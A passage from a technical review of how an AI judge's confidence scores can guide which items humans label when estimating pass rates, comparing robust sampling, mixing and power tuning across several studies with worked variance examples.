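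Suppose an evaluator estimates error rates of 0.40 and 0.001 and sets π in proportion to their square roots. The variance ratio would be 0.29 if these estimates were correct, but it is 2.52 if the confident group's true error rate is 0.10, as shown in the discussion of recalibration.

To repair this, Li and colleagues choose the ρ that performs best under the most harmful error in the estimates, up to a set size. They add an unknown error ε to each item's ê² and minimize the largest value that the estimated variance could take:

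minimize over ρ: the maximum over ε of (1/n) Σ (ê² + ε) / π_ρ

By default, the squares of the ε values may add up to no more than c². The most harmful choice makes ε proportional to 1/π, which puts the largest hidden errors on the items least likely to reach a human. The maximum then has a simple form:

(1/n) Σ ê²/π_ρ + (c/n) × √( Σ 1/π_ρ² )

The first term is the original estimate, and the second penalizes large weights and is smallest under uniform sampling. A larger allowance c moves the chosen rule closer to uniform. The allowance covers errors of typical size c/√n, so with 10,000 items, c = 5 allows the estimated error rates to be off by about 0.05.

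The table applies this to the evaluator who estimated 0.40 and 0.001, using the linear path. The uncertain group's true error rate is 0.40 in the last two columns. The ratios come from the variance formula and are not published results.

| Allowance c | Chosen ρ | Variance ratio if the confident group's true rate is 0.10 | Variance ratio if it is 0.001, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.52 | 0.29 |
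| 1 | 0.38 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Even a small allowance removes most of the harm, and the loss if the estimates were right grows slowly as the allowance increases. An allowance of 5 seems a good compromise here, but an evaluator could not tell this from the table without knowing the true error rates.

Li and colleagues suggest setting the allowance c by cross-validation, in which the evaluator repeatedly fits the error estimate on part of the labels and checks it on the rest. This works if the burn-in contains some of the errors that matter. If humans found no confident errors in the burn-in, every part of it supports the same mistaken estimate, and cross-validation cannot correct it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of c can make the rule too close to uniform sampling or too far from it, and leave the best choice to future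 work.

They also tried making the allowance a percentage of each estimate, which worked less well, probably because a percentage of a near-zero estimate is also near zero. The items on which the judge appears almost perfect therefore get the least protection. In their two-region simulation, limiting the allowance to the region with underestimated errors was only slightly better than using one allowance for all items.

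### Two guarantees with different conditions

The 1/τ limit holds for any judge and any number of items, and the evaluator doesn't need to estimate the judge's errors. But the variance can still be higher than with uniform sampling. With τ = 0.5, it could be up to twice as high.

Robust sampling has a stronger guarantee, that the result will be no worse than either uniform sampling or the original rule, but it depends on more assumptions. Li and colleagues prove this guarantee for large samples, assuming that the chosen ρ approaches the best one as the data grow. They show that ρ converges this way if the error estimates become accurate for all kinds of items, the best ρ is unique, and the inclusion probabilities stay above some positive minimum. The error estimates can be badly wrong when the burn-in is small.

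The judge in the earlier example gives an error probability of 0.001 on confident items but is wrong on 2% of them. A burn-in of 100 random labels contains about 80 confident items, and about 20% of the time humans find no errors among them. When this happens, a search that uses the observed error rates returns ρ = 0, and the variance ratio on the remaining items is 13.6. Restricting the search to the linear path with ρ at least 0.25 reduces the ratio to 0.85. This restriction combines the two methods, because the search can still find a better rule, and the 1/τ limit keeps the ratio below 4 if the search picks a bad one.

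A worst-case allowance does not fully guarantee "never worse than uniform" either, even when it covers the actual mistakes in the error estimates. The method ensures that the chosen rule's worst-case variance is no higher than uniform sampling's worst-case variance, which may be higher than uniform sampling's actual variance. In the last row of the table above, the allowance just covers the difference between 0.001 and 0.10, and the method guarantees a ratio of at most about 1.07, although the actual ratio is 0.90.

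### Power tuning and its limits

Mixing changes which items humans label. Power tuning changes how much the estimate relies on the judge's verdicts. It is the name for choosing the factor λ that Gligorić and colleagues put on each verdict, a technique from earlier work on prediction-powered inference:

estimate = (1/n) × Σ [ λf + (Y − λf) × ξ/π ]

With λ = 1 this is the usual estimate, and with λ = 0 the verdicts drop out and only the weighted human labels remain. For given inclusion probabilities, the variance is lowest at

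λ = E[ Yf × (1/π − 1) ] / E[ f² × (1/π − 1) ]

For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the judge's passes that humans would confirm, giving more weight to items that are unlikely to be sent to a human for labeling. If humans would confirm nearly all of those passes, λ is close to 1.

Gligorić and colleagues conclude that, for any sampling rule, miscalibrated confidence scores "can never" hurt their estimator, because it performs at least as well as it would with λ = 0. In their abstract, they also promise results no less accurate than those from human annotations alone. But in their discussion, they say inaccurate confidence scores could lead to poor inclusion probabilities and a larger error than uniform sampling, or even human labels alone, would produce.

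The two statements compare the method with different baselines. Power tuning chooses the best λ for the inclusion probabilities that the evaluator has already used, so the tuned estimate can't be worse than the λ = 0 estimate with the same labels and weights. But a study with only human labels would normally choose its items uniformly. Setting λ to 0 removes the judge's verdicts from the formula, but the judge's confidence has still influenced which items humans labeled.

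The ten-thousand-item example with the overconfident judge shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the true pass rate is 60% in both groups and the judge's errors are split evenly between undeserved passes and undeserved fails.

| Sampling rule | λ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-guided | 0 | 6.8 points |
| Confidence-guided | 0.91 (best) | 2.8 points |
| Confidence-guided | 1 | 2.9 points |
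| Equal mixture (τ = 0.5) | 0.90 (best) | 1.8 points |
| Uniform | 0.87 (best) | 1.8 points |
| Plain average of 500 random human labels | – | 2.2 points |

Under confidence-guided sampling, the tuned estimate is much better than the one with λ = 0, as Gligorić and colleagues' result implies, but still worse than the average of 500 randomly chosen human labels. Part of the 6.8-point standard error comes from dividing by the number of items instead of the total weight of the labels. Dividing by the total weight would lower it to about 4.3 points, which is still about twice the standard error of the random-label average.

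Power tuning makes little difference here because the judge's verdicts are fairly good and the problem is the weights. An equal mixture corrects the weights, which lowers the standard error from 2.8 to 1.8 points. Power tuning is more useful when the verdicts are poor but the inclusion probabilities are reasonable. With uniform sampling and enough labels to estimate λ well, power tuning ensures that a bad judge makes the estimate no worse than it would be if the same formula left out the judge's verdicts.

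An evaluator can use both a mixed rule and a coefficient λ. The proof of the 1/τ limit requires only that every inclusion probability is at least τb, so it also holds with Y − λf in place of Y − f. For any fixed λ, a mixed rule therefore has at most 1/τ times the label-dependent variance of uniform sampling with the same λ.

Power tuning also complicates comparisons between sampling rules. In their experiments, Gligorić and colleagues tune λ for the confidence-guided method but fix it at 1 for the uniform baseline. Part of any advantage over that baseline may therefore come from the better λ rather than the choice of items. They credit power tuning for their method's lead over the baseline in the noise test described earlier.

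## What happened when real confidence scores chose the labels

A few experiments have used a model's own confidence to choose items for human labeling and compared the result with uniform sampling. The two most informative seem to disagree. Gligorić and colleagues report large gains with GPT-4o's stated confidence, while Li and colleagues found that sampling directly on the same scores often gave wide intervals. Most of the disagreement comes from how each group processed the scores before sampling and what they compared the results with.

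In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers take a data set in which every item already has a label, hide the labels, and reveal only those that a sampling rule selects. They can repeat the selection hundreds of times to see how much the estimate varies, which an evaluator with a real budget cannot do.

### Sampling on unadjusted scores

Li and colleagues ran five tests on real data, with 500 trials at each of several labeling budgets. In each test, they compared uniform sampling, confidence-guided sampling and their own robust sampling, which searches for the best compromise between the other two. All three used the same predictions at full weight, so the effective sample size depended only on which items humans labeled.

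| Data | Quantity estimated | Source of predictions | Guided rule samples in proportion to |
|---|---|---|---|
| US election survey, 2020 | Approval of Biden's political messaging | Small neural network | Smaller of p and 1 − p, or a fitted error |
| California census survey, 2019 | Effect of age on income | Boosted decision trees | A fitted error |
| News articles | Share that lean right | GPT-4o | 1 − stated confidence |
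| Online requests | Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | GPT-4o | 1 − stated confidence |
| News headlines | Share containing misinformation | GPT-4o | 1 − stated confidence |

In the election survey, the network predicted each person's approval from demographic data. When Li and colleagues trained it on a small data set, its probabilities were poor, and confidence-guided sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling. The results also varied much more between trials, because a few people had extreme inclusion probabilities. Robust sampling did better than both.

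They then replaced the network's own uncertainty with an error estimate fitted to burn-in labels. After a short burn-in, guided sampling had a significantly higher variance than uniform sampling. It did better than uniform sampling only as the burn-in grew and the error estimate improved. Robust sampling was never worse than either, whatever the burn-in size. It stayed close to uniform sampling when the burn-in was short and moved toward guided sampling when more labels were available. The census test, where the outcome was a number instead of a yes-or-no label, showed the same pattern.

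The three text tasks are closest to ordinary use of an AI judge, because the inclusion probabilities came directly from a language model's stated confidence. On these tasks, guided sampling often gave wide intervals. Robust sampling was essentially never worse than either alternative and was sometimes much better than both. Li and colleagues plot these results without giving the numbers, so the typical size of the loss is hard to state.

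The intervals from all three rules contained the true value about 90% of the time, which was the target. Poor confidence scores therefore made the intervals wider but did not push their coverage well below the target. The text tasks, like the earlier coverage tests, probably had few inclusion probabilities near zero.

### A simulation that the variance formula predicts

Li and colleagues report that in the two-region simulation described earlier, flawed error estimates made 1,400 guided labels worth only 1,213 uniform ones. The variance-ratio formula predicts about 1,220, assuming the items are spread evenly across the range and the second parameter of each error distribution is a variance.

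The formula also works for robust sampling. If we assume the geometric path and use Li and colleagues' allowance for estimation error, it predicts an effective sample size of about 1,490, and they measured 1,491.

An evaluator who knew the typical error in each region could have reached about 1,500. Choosing items by region could therefore gain at most about 7%, while using the flawed estimates lost 13%. Robust sampling started from the flawed estimates and still achieved nearly all of the possible gain. This test was favorable to robust sampling, because with only two regions the path from the guided rule to uniform sampling passes through the best rule. Real confidence scores have more levels, so the best rule will usually lie off that path.

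### Large gains on five annotation tasks

Gligorić and colleagues estimated five quantities from three collections of human-written text. Two were the effects of hedging and of first-person plural pronouns such as "we" on how polite a request seems. The third was an odds ratio comparing how often news headlines with and without words such as "expert" and "proven" present global warming as serious. The last two were the shares of news articles that lean left and right.

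They compared their method with two baselines: randomly chosen human labels alone, and uniformly chosen human labels combined with the model's annotations. The table shows the gain in effective sample size over human labels alone, with 500 labels and 100 trials.

| Quantity | Guided, GPT-4o | Uniform, GPT-4o | Guided, GPT-3.5 | Uniform, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging | +30% | −17% | +32% | −12% |
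| Effect of "we" | +319% | −8% | +321% | −6% |
| Stance on global warming | +103% | +14% | +83% | −11% |
| Left-leaning share | +30% | +21% | +17% | +4% |
| Right-leaning share | +64% | +61% | +23% | +11% |

Using GPT-4o's annotations without human labels would have been a mistake in most of these tasks. For the stance task, the estimated odds ratio was in the wrong direction and its intervals never contained the true value, even though GPT-4o agreed with human annotators more closely on that task than on politeness or political bias.

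The guided method did better than uniform sampling in every row. Dividing its effective sample size by that of uniform sampling gives a rough comparison on the baseline that Li and colleagues use. With GPT-4o, the guided method's effective sample size is larger by 56% for hedging, 356% for "we", 78% for stance, 8% for the left-leaning share and 2% for the right-leaning share. The 2% difference is small enough to be due to chance.

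The two shares are averages, like a pass rate, so they are the best guide to what an evaluator should expect. The 2% to 8% advantage is modest, and part of it may come from power tuning, which only the guided method used.

### Gains that did not come from confidence

The largest gain, for the effect of "we", probably has little to do with the judge. When the goal is to estimate a regression coefficient, an item's chance of being sent for human labeling also depends on its influence on that coefficient. If few requests contain "we", each one that does has a large influence, so the rule sends many more of them to humans.

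Suppose 6% of requests contain the word, and politeness is about equally common with and without it. A random sample of 500 would include about 30 requests with the word. Labeling 250 with the word and 250 without it would give the same precision as about 2,200 random labels, a gain of more than 340%. An evaluator could select these requests with a word search, without an AI judge. The gain would be smaller for a more common feature, which hedging may be.

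The GPT-3.5 results support this explanation. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 hardly changed the guided gains for the two politeness effects, but it cut the gain for the right-leaning share from 64% to 23%. If the judge's confidence had produced the politeness gains, switching judges should have changed them too.

Gligorić and colleagues added noise to GPT-4o's confidence scores in the stance task, which had no influence factor. At the highest noise level, the scores no longer differed significantly between right and wrong annotations. The table shows the gains over using human labels alone.

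| Sampling rule | 500 labels | 1,150 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guided, original scores | +43% | +28% |
| Guided, noise variance 0.2 | +41% | +25% |
| Guided, noise variance 0.4 | +43% | +26% |
| Guided, noise variance 0.6 | +40% | +27% |
| Guided, noise variance 0.8 | +41% | +26% |
| Uniform | −3% | +17% |

Gligorić and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to poor confidence scores, which is true for this kind of noise. But the table suggests that the original scores contributed very little, since making them almost useless lowered the effective sample size by only about 2% at either budget. The rest of the guided method's lead over uniform sampling must have come from something else.

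They credit power tuning, and a rough calculation for estimating an average supports this explanation. If the annotations and human labels had a correlation of 0.6, power tuning with uniformly chosen labels would give gains of 39% with 500 labels and 22% with 1,150, close to the measured 41% and 26%. The stance task estimates an odds ratio instead of an average, so the agreement is only suggestive.

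The guided gain on the stance task with 500 labels and no added noise also differs between the noise test and the main results. It is 43% in one and 103% in the other, and Gligorić and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 2% comes from comparisons within the noise test, so it doesn't depend on which figure is right, but the discrepancy makes the 78% advantage over uniform sampling uncertain.

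### Why the two papers reach opposite results

Both papers estimate the right-leaning share and the effect of hedging, using the GPT-4o annotations and confidence scores from Gligorić and colleagues. Their methods differ in four ways.

| | Gligorić and colleagues | Li and colleagues, guided rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores used for sampling | Error predicted from confidence, then a square root | 1 − stated confidence |
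| Weight on the annotations | Power-tuned | Full |
| Extra weight on influential items | Yes, for the politeness effects | No |
| Main baseline | Human labels alone | Uniform sampling with the same annotations |

One paper's numbers look much larger because of its baseline. On the right-leaning share, a gain of 64% over human labels alone shrinks to about 2% over uniform sampling combined with the AI annotations. But the baseline can't explain why the confidence-guided rule helps in one paper and does harm in the other, because Gligorić and colleagues' method also beat uniform sampling.

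Power tuning explains part of that lead. For the two politeness effects, using GPT-4o's annotations at full weight gave worse estimates than human labels alone, so a method that can reduce the weight has an advantage. However, power tuning does little to correct for a bad choice of items, as the ten-thousand-item example showed.

The learned error model is therefore the most likely reason the same scores did no harm on the right-leaning share. In an invented example, GPT-4o states 70% confidence on half the articles and is wrong on 40% of them, and it states 95% confidence on the other half and is wrong on 25%. Such a judge is only moderately accurate and is most overconfident where its stated confidence is highest.

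| Sampling in proportion to | Less confident half sampled more often by a factor of | Variance ratio | 500 labels are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − stated confidence | 6 | 1.70 | 293 uniform labels |
| Square root of 1 − stated confidence | 2.4 | 1.10 | 456 uniform labels |
| Square root of the measured error rate | 1.3 | 0.99 | 507 uniform labels |

The first rule does serious harm, and the third is almost the same as uniform sampling. This would produce the results in both papers. Learned error rates remove the harm but leave little gain, as in the earlier recalibration example.

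For the effect of hedging, another likely reason is that the guided rule left out the influence factor. Li and colleagues describe sampling only by stated confidence, so their rule would not have favored the requests that most influence the coefficient.

Neither paper changes one component at a time. A direct test would pair both raw and learned scores with both fixed and tuned weights, and compare all four combinations with uniform sampling that also uses power tuning. If the explanation here is correct, learning the error rates would remove most of the harm even with fixed weights, but tuning the weights while keeping raw scores would not.

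### When a good prediction comes with a poor estimate of its error

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested an automatic rater on Attributed Question Answering, a data set in which humans judged whether a system's answer was correct and supported by the document it cited. The rater was an 11-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to check whether one text supports another. They estimated its squared error as p(1 − p), where p is the probability it assigned to the answer being supported.

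They collected human labels for the first 200 items, used them to recalibrate the rater and set the sampling rule, and then sampled from the rest for further labeling. Both a fixed sampling rate and uncertainty-based sampling improved on human labels alone. Uncertainty-based sampling was only slightly better than the fixed rate, both here and in their comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1. The rater was fairly accurate on average, but its estimated uncertainty varied little between items.

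They conclude that the uncertainty estimate was far from perfect, because the oracle rule described earlier often did much better. The gap probably overstates how much an evaluator could gain, because the oracle used the rater's actual error on each item, not just the probability of an error. Suppose a judge is wrong on 10% of items and nothing observable separates those items from the rest. No uncertainty estimate could then beat uniform sampling, but an oracle that samples in proportion to the actual errors would cut the label-dependent variance by about 90%.

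A recent test on a stronger model also suggests that confidence is more useful for predicting accuracy than for deciding where to add labels. In the audits described earlier, Choi and colleagues divided GPT-5.5's 8,000 answers into bands by its stated confidence. The model was right on 80.5% of the questions. The table shows the typical error in estimated accuracy. Its first row and last column are calculated from the 80.5% figure and the size of the test set.

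| How 200 labels were divided | Typical error | Equivalent random labels |
|---|---|---|
| At random, without bands | 2.8 points | 200 |
| Equal number from each band | 4.56 points | 73 |
| In proportion to each band's size | 2.46 points | about 250 |
| Best possible division | 2.41 points | about 260 |

Most answers fell in the most confident bands, so having humans label equal numbers from each band put too few labels where most of the data was. Equal allocation shifted labels toward the uncertain answers and wasted almost two-thirds of the budget.

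Dividing the labels in proportion to band size gives every answer the same chance of selection. Confidence then affects only how the labels are combined, and this alone helped as much as about 50 extra labels would have. The best possible division, which an evaluator could not know in advance, would have added the equivalent of only about 10 more. Liu and colleagues' mixed results with bands based on a judge's scores fit this pattern.

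As described earlier, Sfyraki and Wang's survey tests also showed little or no benefit, and so did Lyu and colleagues' attempt to send humans the items with large predicted errors.

### Wide intervals and missed effects

An inefficient choice of labels makes researchers more likely to miss real effects. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of error in 37 social science annotation tasks. They collected 13 million annotations from 18 language models and used them to test 2,361 hypotheses, checking whether each conclusion matched the one from human labels.

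They also tested 21 combinations of ways to choose which items humans label and ways to correct the results, including Gligorić and colleagues' method. With 100 human labels and no model annotations, researchers found an effect where none existed about 10% of the time. Adding model annotations without a correction raised that rate to 30–40%.

Statistical corrections brought false positives back down to the intended rate but increased the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. This figure covers both Gligorić and colleagues' method and an earlier correction that uses uniform sampling, so it does not show whether choosing items by confidence led to more or fewer missed effects.

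The increase occurs partly because corrected intervals include the uncertainty from having few human labels. An uncorrected analysis treats thousands of model annotations as if they were human labels, so its intervals are very narrow and it finds many effects, some of them false. Baumann and colleagues recommend relying on human labels alone when false positives are the main concern.

The size of this drawback depends on the sampling rule. In the ten-thousand-item example, suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model with a true pass rate of 60% passes more than 55% of items. With 500 labels and the overconfident judge, the lower end of the 95% interval would be above 55% in about 79% of runs under uniform sampling, but only 42% under confidence-guided sampling. If the square-root rule used measured error rates instead, this would happen in about 83% of runs.

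### Newer judges and stronger judged models

Most of this evidence comes from older models. Gligorić and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Li and colleagues reused its output. In both papers, the language model labeled text written by people, so neither paper tested a model judging another model's output.

Two experiments each used a 2026 model's stated confidence to organize human labeling, but neither used it to correct an AI judge's average verdict. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.5's confidence in its own answers, and Lail used gpt-5.6-terra's confidence in its predictions of human opinion.

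The comparison of GPT-4 with Claude 2.1 comes closest to a weak judge grading stronger models. The cheap rater was a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, probably weaker than both models it graded. But the reference labels came from repeated votes by Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from humans. If the cheap rater and Gemini made the same mistake, the experiment counted the rating as correct. The results could therefore be missing the confident errors that matter most.

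None of these experiments uses a weaker judge's confidence to choose which of a stronger model's answers humans label. Choi and colleagues may already have the data for such a test. In a separate experiment, they had eight models judge one another's answers to the same multiple-choice questions, producing more than 410,000 judgments. Some judges were much weaker than the models they judged; for example, Llama-3.1-8B judged GPT-5.5.

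Each judge gave a yes-or-no judgment and a probability that the answer was correct. Choi and colleagues analyzed only the judgments and did not use the probabilities to choose items. Because every question has a known answer, researchers could simulate uniform, confidence-guided and mixed sampling for all 56 pairs of judge and judged model. This would test whether confidence-guided sampling does worse as the judged model becomes stronger than the judge.
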